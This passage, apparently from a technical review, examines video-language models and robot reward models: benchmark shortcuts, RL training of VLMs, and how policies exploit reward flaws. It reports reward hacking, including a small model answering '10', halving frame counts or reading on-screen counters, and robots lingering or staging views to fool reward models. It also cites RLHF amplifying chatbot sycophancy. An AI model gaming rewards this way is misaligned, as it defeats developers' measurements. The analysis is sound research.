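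Pairing the videos does not remove clues in the text. *Lost in Time* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.2% on MVBench without any video, when guessing would give 27.3%. The paper introduced a benchmark called TVBench to prevent this, and the same model scored 33.6% there without video, almost exactly that benchmark's guessing rate. TempCompass has the same weakness as MVBench. In Song and colleagues' audit, a method given only the answer options came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video.

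*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blocks both kinds of clue. Each of its 600 test items has two videos with nearly the same static content and two questions whose answers swap between the videos. In one pair, one video shows a person shaking a cup and the other shows a person holding it still. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, so random guessing earns credit (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6%.

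GPT-5 scored 46.3% with the videos, 4.5% with one random frame, 3.0% with shuffled frames and 1.5% with no frames. The last three scores are below the guessing rate, as expected if the model gives consistent answers about two videos it cannot tell apart.

### How far the gap has closed

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest TimeBlind score in the February 2026 paper, 56.2%, while people scored 98.2%. It reached that score at five frames per second. At the default rate of one frame per second, where a shaking cup may look much like a still one, it scored 48.2%. At ten frames per second it scored 49.7%, so adding frames did not always help. Models had particular trouble with how an event happened. GPT-5 scored 58.3% on which event took place, but 32.4% on properties such as speed and force. A reward model needs to recognize these properties to judge a task such as "close the drawer without slamming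 it".

The models in that comparison date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at hard temporal questions. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published results on 840 questions that their shortcuts had failed to solve, including 210 about time. Some systems received a fixed set of frames, while others worked as agents with tools to jump to a moment in the video, crop and zoom, or arrange frames in a grid.

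| System | Input | Correct on temporal questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tools | 83.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Tools | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tools | 77.2 |
| Human volunteers | Video | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed frames | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, best open model | Fixed frames | 21.0 |

Three systems outscored the volunteers. They may not do as well on TimeBlind, because Song and colleagues score each question separately rather than in pairs. The selection process also put the open models at a disadvantage by discarding many questions that small open models could answer. Even so, the gap between open and closed models matters for reward modelling, because developers can freely retrain only models whose weights they have.

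Other results suggest that the difficulty depends on how subtle the order is. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) joins clips of two unrelated actions in arbitrary order, so that a model has to watch the video to know which came first. The strongest models answered correctly up to 83% of the time. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can put very similar frames in order. More than half of the models scored below chance, while people scored well above it.

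Two models can also get the same temporal score for different reasons. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) compares two open VLMs, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. One infers the order of events from the positions assigned to the frames and the other from the visual sequence itself, so they fail on opposite inputs. A reward model built on the model that relies on positions could be misled by wrong positions even if the frames showed the right sequence.

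### What reinforcement learning does to the habit

Developers increasingly train VLMs by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. In this setting the VLM is the policy, and a program that checks its answers supplies the reward. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

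Here R is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards for all answers to that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model used the video, so a correct guess is rewarded as much as a correct answer based on the video.

In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained some models on questions about CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects. They trained others on ordering tasks made from real videos, such as putting shuffled frames back in sequence or telling whether a video is playing forward or backward. They then tested the models on 105 new CLEVRER questions with the frames in order, shuffled or missing.

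| Model and training | In order (%) | Shuffled (%) | No frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 37.1 | 40.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after CLEVRER questions | 41.9 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 16.2 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after CLEVRER questions | 35.2 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after ordering tasks | 50.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |

The larger model improved more without the video than with it. Its 4.8-point gain with ordered frames is too small to distinguish from chance on 105 questions. Some of the improvement without frames may come from learning the answer format, since several early scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

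The exception is the smaller model, which, after training on CLEVRER questions, scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Training on the ordering tasks raised its accuracy further but gave it no clear advantage from ordered frames. Practice at sorting frames apparently did not make it rely on their order when answering questions.

Across all the models and test sets, 38 of the 41 estimates of this advantage were compatible with zero. Order may still have played a role. The estimates are imprecise, and Sadhu and Cooper point out that the state of the objects in a shuffled video can still reveal what happened first. For example, a model could infer that an intact egg came before a broken one.

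Better scores in training also did not always lead to better scores elsewhere. After training only on CLEVRER, the 8B model's accuracy on temporal questions from NExT-QA fell from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real videos to the training data prevented most of this loss. In a separate experiment, GRPO was 3.9 points less accurate on CLEVRER than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers. GRPO also showed no clear advantage in using the order of events.

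### Penalizing answers that survive a shuffle

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depended on frame order as training progressed. At each checkpoint, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 640 NExT-QA questions about order or progression, once with the original video and once with shuffled frames. Early in training, 75–78% of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. This share rose sharply between about steps 16 and 24, then levelled off at 91%. A second run with a different random seed produced nearly the same curve.

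Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer, *f* is 1 for an answer in the required format, and *h* is 1 for a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% before settling at 67%. With λ = 2, it settled at 48%.

Fifty steps with λ = 1 reduced the share to 60% if they began before the sharp rise, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% if they began after the behavior was established.

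Accuracy also fell, from 82% without the penalty to 61% with λ = 1 and 55% with λ = 2. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of accuracy that had come from the shortcut. The reward formula may be another cause, because with λ = 1 it can reward wrong answers more than correct ones on questions that don't depend on order. A correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the video is shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

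NExT-QA probably contains many such questions. Buch and colleagues' one-frame probe scored 46.7% on the benchmark's temporal questions, only four points below HGA. The experiment with the penalty shows that it can make a model's answers more sensitive to shuffling. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to follow events, and it tested only one model.

### Reading the counter on a workout video

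Counting repetitions seems to require more than one frame. *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with PushupBench, a benchmark of 446 exercise clips. The best model in the paper's April 2026 results, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the exact count for 42.1% of the clips. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking was right on 8.2%, while a program that always answers "10" would be right on 9.9%. People often exercise in sets of ten, and Qwen's answers clustered around 10.

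During reinforcement learning, the small model found three ways to earn reward without counting. Its reward was

r = max(0, 1 − |predicted count − true count| / true count)

which gives partial credit for a near miss. Answering "10" every time would have earned an average of 0.65 out of 1 on the initial training set, and some checkpoints did almost exactly that.

The second shortcut came from how the researchers prepared the videos. In early runs they sampled two frames for every repetition, so a model could get the right count by halving the number of frames. Its training reward rose steadily, but its benchmark score did not improve.

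The third shortcut was reading numbers off the screen. Many workout videos display a repetition counter or timer, which a model can read from a single frame. A search of 23,040 training answers found references to such text in 3.4% of them. The share was 1.3% for clips with up to five repetitions and 29.4% for those with more than 50. Judging by the percentages, about 12 of the 14 exact answers in that last group came from attempts to read the screen. Across all clips, such attempts produced only about one in twenty of the exact answers, though the search would have missed cases where the model read the counter without mentioning it.

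Li, Chen and colleagues then fixed the sampling rate at five frames per second and removed videos with visible clues and clips with exactly ten repetitions. They also removed a dataset in which many movements were too fast to see at that rate. These removals reduced the training set from 968 clips to 391, but exact accuracy after training rose from 5.9% to 14.5%.

The retrained model also improved on TVBench, from 53.2% to 55.9%. Its score for judging the direction of movement rose by 35.3 points, while its score for counting objects fell by 17.6 points. Because the changes were uneven and only one model family was tested, it is too early to say that counting exercises improve temporal understanding in general. But the same kind of reinforcement learning gave better results when the training videos offered fewer ways to answer without using the movement.

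## What robot reward models give credit for

Liang and colleagues survey robot reward models whose inputs range from a single camera image to a full episode filmed from several angles. Static cues can influence the reward even when the input is a full episode, through the video encoder, the training labels or the way a VLM responds to a prompt.

### One image and a goal

The simplest design is VLM-RM, the CLIP method that rewarded a humanoid for kneeling. LIV (2023) compares the current image with an instruction or a goal image, using a representation learned from videos of people.

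These models have only static evidence to work with, which may be enough for a goal-state task but not for an order-dependent one.

The score can also drop while the robot is doing the right thing. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that backs away from an object to grip it again. If the image looks less like the goal after this move, a model that measures visual distance to the goal may score the retreat as lost progress. Averaging similarity over the whole image can also hide a small but decisive change, such as a flipped switch.

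### A whole clip and a demonstration

RoboCLIP, also from 2023, takes a complete episode as input. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward as the scalar product of two vectors, which a pretrained network produces from the robot's video and a demonstration video. The network comes from Xie and colleagues' work on video classification.

A simplified calculation shows how static cues can enter. Suppose some of the numbers in each vector describe appearance and the others describe motion. If the robot's video has the parts *a* and *m*, and the demonstration has *a′* and *m′*, then

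reward = a · a′ + m · m′

A robot that stands still in front of the right drawer can collect most of the first term, whose size depends on the encoder. The static bias that Kowal and colleagues measured in other video networks suggests that this term could be large. Xie and colleagues' reversal test does not settle the question, because it used I3D, a different network.

### Progress measured in elapsed time

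Progress models such as Robometer train on labels based on elapsed time, so they learn which images tend to appear late in a successful video. If the demonstrations end with a cup on a plate, the model will give a high score to a cup on a plate. It may not have learned to check which cup the instruction named or how the cup got there.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, use pairs of frames instead. For frames *u* and *v* of a demonstration with *T* frames, the model learns to predict

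d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The value is negative when the second frame comes from an earlier moment than the first. Training therefore includes backward as well as forward changes, which encourages the model to distinguish an opening drawer from a closing one. During policy training, the reward is the predicted distance between each frame and the next.

This design can still confuse moments that look alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts an object inside and then withdraws. The hand looks the same on the way in and on the way out, but the first moment is four steps from the end and the second is one. A model that sees only single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames if a task involves a lot of back-and-forth movement.

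Demonstrations also contain few setbacks. ReWiND, a progress model from 2025, creates artificial ones by playing parts of demonstrations backwards and lowering the progress labels to match. Liang and colleagues point out that real setbacks look different. A cup that slips out of a gripper falls to the table, whereas a rewound video shows it retracing its path.

### VLMs that grade an episode

Some VLMs act as success detectors, while RoboReward grades an episode from 1 to 5. A static cue can affect either judgment if one striking image matches part of the instruction and the model treats it as evidence that the whole task was completed.

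Gumbsch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on three demonstrations of a robot picking up a can and putting it in its place. They cut off each demonstration at every possible point and asked the model whether the task was complete. It classified all of the finished clips as complete, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. In tasks of this kind, it often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

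The RoboJev success detector can often distinguish success from failure using only the last frame of a video. Chen tested it on 459 recordings from labs and robots that were not in its robot-specific training data. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.890 with the usual ten frames and 0.776 with only the final frame. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Some of RoboJev's training examples also contained only final views, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

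A high score from the last frame is partly legitimate because RoboJev's prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt. The earlier frames clearly help, but perhaps only by showing where objects started or giving a better view of them. The result does not show whether RoboJev uses the order of the frames.

Final images are less useful for judging sequential tasks. In 2024, Wybitul and colleagues released ViSTa, a dataset of more than 4,000 videos for testing VLMs on tasks that cannot be judged by their final state. It combines single steps into increasingly long sequences, set in a simulated home, Minecraft and the real world. CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o, all now old models, were good at recognizing objects, but only GPT-4o had any real success with sequences.

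### Scrambled and repeated frames

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* measured how four reward models respond to changes in timing. Its own model, DiTaR, scores how well changes in a video fit learned task dynamics. The others were ReWiND and two models based on video prediction, VIPER and Diffusion Reward. VIPER rewards frames to which a video model assigns high probability given the preceding ones, and Diffusion Reward uses a diffusion model's uncertainty in a similar way.

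The researchers took videos of successful attempts by a real robot and in MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks. They shuffled nearby frames, shifted frames by up to two positions, or rearranged longer pieces of video. In a separate test, they moved the camera without changing the robot's behaviour. The table shows the percentage change in reward, but for the moved camera it shows only the size of the change, not its direction.

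| Video and alteration | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, nearby frames shuffled | −22.2 | −10.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| MetaWorld, frames shifted | −19.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| MetaWorld, longer pieces shuffled | −28.9 | −9.3 | +0.5 | −15.9 |
| Real robot, nearby frames shuffled | −3.2 | −10.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Real robot, longer pieces shuffled | −7.0 | −11.8 | −1.6 | +19.1 |
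| MetaWorld, camera moved | 24.3 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 59.5 |
| Real robot, camera moved | 4.2 | 10.2 | 32.3 | 60.8 |

ReWiND's reward hardly changed when nearby frames were out of order, but it changed by about 60% when the camera moved. Diffusion Reward showed a similar pattern, so for both models the look of the image mattered far more than the order of nearby frames. Rearranging longer segments of the video lowered ReWiND's reward in simulation but raised it by 19.1% on the real robot.

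This comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tested their own method against rivals they retrained themselves, although they used the rivals' published code. DiTaR also did not do best on every test, since VIPER's reward fell further on real-robot video. The four rewards have different units, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

A small change in reward after shuffling can be correct. If a progress model scores every frame correctly and two neighbouring frames swap places, the average score should stay about the same. The camera test is easier to interpret because moving the camera does not change the task, so the reward should not change. DiTaR was the most stable of the four models on this test, but in simulation its reward still changed about as much when the camera moved as when nearby frames were shuffled.

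The researchers also ran a hold test, repeating frames in 16 successful episodes from Bridge, a dataset of robot videos, and in 16 from the real-robot recordings. VIPER's reward rose by 7.0% on Bridge and 5.3% on the real-robot recordings, and Diffusion Reward's rose by 0.9% and 6.8%. DiTaR's fell by 21.1% and 26.4%. The first two models' rewards probably rose because repeated frames are easy to predict, so a model that rewards predictability will give a still video a higher reward.

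VIPER was good at detecting disturbed frames. When the researchers disturbed only the middle third of MetaWorld videos, drops in VIPER's reward separated that part from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91 for shifted frames and 0.96 for shuffled ones. DiTaR scored 0.95 and 1.00. A reward model can therefore detect scrambled frames and still give a higher reward to a video in which less happens.

### A perfect score for a clock

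RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026, uses failures that occurred naturally instead of artificially altered videos of successful attempts. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies controlling five types of real robot on 52 tasks, with up to three camera views of each attempt.

Annotators divided each instruction into conditions and went through the recordings frame by frame, marking when the robot met a condition, failed to meet it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task at each moment. This score falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. Liang and colleagues then grouped recordings into four contrast suites:

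| Suite | What it separates | Example of a failure or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | A motion and its intended effect | The robot presses a switch, but it does not flip |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A successful movement and the correct one | The robot puts an object in the wrong place or skips a required earlier step |
| Persistence/Reversal | A lasting result and one that is later lost | The robot puts books on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over |
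| Visibility | What happened and what the camera shows | The robot places an object outside the wrist camera's view |

They tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general VLMs, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

A common way to test progress models is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. A good progress model should usually give later frames higher scores. But Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and outputs only the fraction of time elapsed, and its VOC was a perfect 1.000, higher than any evaluator's.

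A second test checked whether evaluators notice lost progress. It compared moments one second apart and used only the 17,381 pairs between which the state of the task had changed. Progress fell in 1,702 of them. The score for detecting these falls is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of predicted falls that were real and *R* is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. The elapsed-time control scored 0, because time never runs backwards.

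A third measure, Kendall's τₐ, checks whether final scores put different attempts at a task in the right order:

τₐ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The control also scored 0 here because it gives every attempt the same final score. The table shows the control and some of the evaluators. The general VLMs received each video as a sequence of frames.

| Evaluator | VOC | F1 for lost progress | τₐ for final scores |
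|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.236 | 0.390 |

RoboReward has a high VOC but almost never detects lost progress, partly because its five grades are too coarse. Its output stayed the same across 73% of the changes. Many other specialized models had the opposite problem, and the median one predicted a fall in a quarter of the cases where progress had risen.

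Overall accuracy can hide these errors because about 90% of the changes are rises, so Liang and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for rises and falls. Even so, a program that always answers "rising" scored 0.474, higher than half of the 18 specialized models tested on single-camera views.

### Why time is a separate shortcut

Relying on elapsed time is a different shortcut from relying on appearance. Suppose one model scores "close the drawer" by how closed the drawer looks, and another scores it by a frame's position in the video. They give identical scores to four frames of a closing drawer but disagree when the video runs backwards:

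| Video and model | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closing, either model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Video reversed, appearance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Video reversed, elapsed time | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The appearance-based model is right here, because the drawer is now opening and the task is becoming less complete. The time-based model scores this as steady progress towards a closed drawer. On a task where order matters, both models could be wrong.

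A remedy for one shortcut can increase reliance on the other. GVL, a method for estimating progress with a VLM, shuffles the frames so that the VLM has to judge the content of each one. This prevents the VLM from inferring progress from a frame's position in the video, but it also hides the order of events. On RRM-Bench-1K, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 of 0.240 for lost progress with GVL and 0.305 with frames in the correct order. The prompts also differed, so frame order may not explain the whole gap.

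Training data can make elapsed time an easy cue to learn. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate from eight frames how many seconds remain until a task is complete. If the frames are in order and evenly spaced, the correct answers decrease in nearly equal steps. A model can learn this pattern without relying much on the images.

To prevent this, they sampled frames at irregular times and put half of the training sequences in random order. The other half moved mostly forwards with occasional steps back. They also used an attention mask, which limits what each part of the network can access, so that the model could not calculate one time estimate from the others.

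They then tested versions of the model without some of these measures on 976 recordings from six datasets that were not in the training data. Each version had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training method | Average τₐ |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 |
| Without the attention mask | 0.611 |
| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without shuffled order | 0.159 |

If there were no ties, a τₐ of 0.704 would mean that the model ordered about 85% of pairs correctly, while 0.159 would mean 58%, little better than chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that without shuffling, a frame's position became a strong substitute for progress. Spacing the frames evenly lowered τₐ almost as much, even though the frames were still shuffled.

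Shuffling has a second effect that could explain part of this result. The model also learned to predict the time between neighbouring frames, which is never negative when frames are in their original order. Removing the shuffling therefore also removed every example of a step backwards in time. The experiment shows that shuffling was essential to this model, but not how much of the benefit came from hiding the frames' original order.

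RynnValue's results on RRM-Bench-1K also suggest that hiding elapsed time from a reward model is not enough to make it good at detecting lost progress. The 8-billion-parameter version has a low VOC, as expected if it relies less on time, but it detects lost progress only slightly better than Robometer does.

Liang and colleagues looked separately at attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished. For nearly two-thirds of the evaluators, scores on most of these attempts followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. These evaluators may be responding to the arm's movements rather than counting frames, since an arm that goes through the usual stages of reaching, lifting and releasing may look increasingly successful even if it has picked up the wrong object.

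### Wrong places, lost results and hidden views

Final scores were more reliable than moment-by-moment scores. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. RoboReward was also useful for filtering whole recordings, despite its poor detection of setbacks. Of the 10% of attempts it scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

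Some models often gave failed attempts as much credit as successful ones. Liang and colleagues examined 34 failures in which the robot's action had no effect or broke a condition of the instruction, and counted how many each model scored at least as high as the median final score of successful attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

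Placing an object in the wrong location was especially hard to detect as it happened. An evaluator that predicts falls at random will catch some of these errors, so Liang and colleagues compared the share each evaluator caught with how often it predicted a fall overall. The VLMs beat this baseline by 10 to 36 percentage points when the robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly. For the 54 falls after a wrong placement, no VLM beat it by more than 4 points. Robometer, a specialized model, beat it by 19 points, but no specialized model caught more than half of these falls.

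A wrong placement looks like progress to a reward model that doesn't compare the destination with the instruction. A single clear image can show that a cup is on the wrong plate, so this error need not involve the order of events. More temporal information would not help a model that ignores which plate was named in the instruction.

Liang and colleagues also tested how much the instruction mattered. They took moments when the robot had finished a smaller part of a task, such as handling one object, but not the whole. They scored the same video with an instruction for the finished part and with the full instruction. The score should be higher with the first instruction, because the robot has completed that part. It was higher in 68–90% of cases for general VLMs, but only in 29–38% for the four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that compares pairs of images.

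Evaluators responded more clearly when a robot undid something it had achieved. The largest version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68% of these losses of progress, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. However, all 66 losses came from only seven attempts. In one of them, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five dropped to 0.05 or below, but VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 ended with higher scores than before the accident.

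Some evaluators reported progress when the task was not visible. Twenty-two videos contained no evidence of what had happened to the task. When the VLMs received two frames at a time and had to choose between progress and regress, with no "cannot tell" option, six of the seven chose progress in 55–99% of cases. When they received the whole sequence and could repeat the same score, they reported an increase at most 7.2% of the time.

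Additional cameras can supply evidence that the main view lacks. On recordings with three synchronized views, GPT-6.1 Sol's average F1 for rises and falls increased from 0.635 with the main view to 0.727 with all three. It also did better than a majority vote over its answers for each view alone, so it was combining information from different cameras. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views as tiles in a single image, did not improve.

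## How optimization turns an appearance cue into wrong behaviour

A scoring error harms training when it lets a wrong attempt score as high as a correct one. The way the reward model combines the scores of individual frames partly determines which wrong attempts can score that high.

### Attempts that receive the same score

If the reward is the average of per-frame scores, all orderings of the same frames tie, as with the opening and closing drawer. Grouping frames that look alike reveals a second weakness:

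average = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + q_K·s_K

Here *s* is the score of one kind of view, such as a closed drawer, and *q* is the share of frames that show it. A policy can therefore raise its score by spending more frames in the highest-scoring view.

If the reward depends only on the last frame, all paths whose last frames look alike get the same score, including those that break the instruction along the way. Wang and colleagues call such groups of behaviours equivalence classes and attribute them to the compression of a complex goal into a simple score.

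Four kinds of wrong behaviour can exploit these ties:

| Wrong behaviour | Example | If the reward averages all frames | If the reward reads only the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the action | Closing a drawer instead of opening it | Ties with the correct action | Usually scores lower, because the ending differs |
| Lingering in a high-scoring pose | Holding the handle of a half-open drawer | Scores higher if the pose beats the average frame of a complete attempt | Scores higher only if the pose beats the finished state |
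| Skipping a required step | Putting a cup on the rack without rinsing it | Scores higher if the missing frames would have scored low | Ties if the step leaves no visible trace |
| Staging the final view | Placing the gripper so that it seems to hold an object | Gains only while the view lasts | Can tie with success |

Staging has happened in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a robot that exploited its reward model by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. In a video generator, lingering appears as motion collapse, in which its clips lose motion.

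A policy that skips steps can outscore a better policy, not just tie with it. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a worse choice can never score higher than a better one, but the robot still earns no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

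### Paying for every moment in a good state

Many learning algorithms maximize the sum of the rewards received at every step. If the rewards are positive, staying longer in a good state increases the sum, so the incentive to stay can be even stronger than with an average. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes two early cases. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles near it.

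Those rewards were hand-written, but learned rewards can have the same flaw. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for steps that resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines a common version in which the reward can never be negative. In its example, the step from the start to a middle state earns about 0.3, the step from there to the goal about 0.48, and a step back to the start almost nothing. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the direct route earns about 0.77. A route that returns to the start once before finishing earns about 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice.

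One remedy is to pay only for changes in progress. If Φ_t is the progress at step *t*, the reward for that step is Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}. All the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

total = Φ_T − Φ₀

A policy rewarded only for progress gets nothing for holding a pose. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, uses this kind of reward. The bulb stays in its socket once the robot has fitted it, so giving a reward at every step that the bulb is in place would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out.

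*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin et al., 2026) proves that rewarding the current level of progress at each step can favour an unfinished attempt over a finished one. Suppose a task has four equal parts and lasts ten steps. An agent that completes three parts immediately and then waits receives 0.75 ten times, for a total of 7.5. An agent that advances steadily and finishes receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives them totals of 0.75 and 1, so the agent that finishes scores higher.

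They also compared the two methods in training, using an agent that inspects images with software tools. The agent fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks when it was rewarded for changes in progress and 22.6% when it was rewarded for its current level of progress. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. An agent with no progress reward completed 23.8%. A program checked progress against known answers, so rewarding the current level can be a bad design even when the reward contains no visual errors.

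However, rewarding the change in progress at each step has the same weakness as scoring only the last frame. The total reward depends only on where an attempt starts and ends, so every route between the same two states receives the same total. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the reward depends only on the progress values before and after each step and gives no net reward for losing progress and regaining it. Any such reward must be a difference of this kind.

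*World Potential Model* (2026) describes a compromise. Take two attempts whose progress over three moments is 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1. Paying for changes gives them the same total. The alternative return is

G = (1 − ρ)(Φ₁ + ρΦ₂) + ρ²Φ₃

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much weight later moments receive. The first attempt earns 1 and the second earns 1 − ρ(1 − ρ), or 0.75 when ρ is 0.5. The formula therefore detects the temporary loss. But it is again a weighted average of progress values, so an attempt that holds 0.9 throughout can outscore one that rises slowly to 1.

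### How a penalty for change shapes training

These ties and errors show which behaviours could benefit, but not how far training will move towards them. A standard calculation gives an answer for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. The objective is

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[R] is the average reward under the new policy π. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from the initial policy π₀, and it is zero only if they are identical. A larger β increases the penalty for this difference, which makes optimization weaker.

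Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the proof for an agent's whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of events. For each trajectory τ, define

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two terms of the objective gives

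J(π) = −β · Σ π(τ) · log[π(τ) / (π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β))]
= β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term in the last line does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes this objective.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one behaviour scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) at β = 0.2, and by *e*⁴ (about 55) at β = 0.05. Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output or outputs.

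The same formula works for groups of attempts, such as all successes. A group's new share is its old share multiplied by the group's average of exp(R/β) and divided by the average over all attempts. When β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, so

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (group's mean reward − overall mean reward) / β]

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward exceeds the average reward of the rollouts (attempts by the policy) it is compared with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this rule and uses it to explain why training can make a chatbot agree with users' false beliefs more often. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule's predictions on robot policies.

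Strong optimization depends more on the highest scores than weak optimization does. Suppose clumsy attempts to stage the final view score 0.1 nine times out of ten and 1 the other time, when the view happens to line up perfectly. They average 0.19. If other attempts average 0.28, weak optimization makes staging rarer, but strong optimization can make it more common because it selects the attempts that score 1.

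The formula is idealized. A robot controls its movements but not whether the handle slips, so it may be unable to reproduce the ideal distribution of trajectories. Luo and colleagues also note that the formula only makes existing behaviours more or less likely, whereas training a full robot policy can create new ones.

### An invented drawer example

In this invented example, a robot must open a drawer, and a reward model averages its scores for ten frames. It gives a closed drawer 0.2, a hand on a half-open drawer 0.9 and an open drawer 0.8. Scoring the half-open drawer above the open one is a plausible error, since Schroeder and colleagues found that reward models often gave moderate progress scores for proximity or alignment even when the task was not completed.

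A proper opening has three closed frames, four half-open frames and three open frames:

(3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.66

A robot that reaches the half-open position before the first sampled frame and stays there scores 0.9. Initially, 10% of attempts succeed, 5% linger and 85% fail in other ways and score 0.2. The reweighting formula then gives these results:

| β | Success (%) | Lingering (%) | Other failures (%) | Average reward |
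|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 77 | 0.33 |
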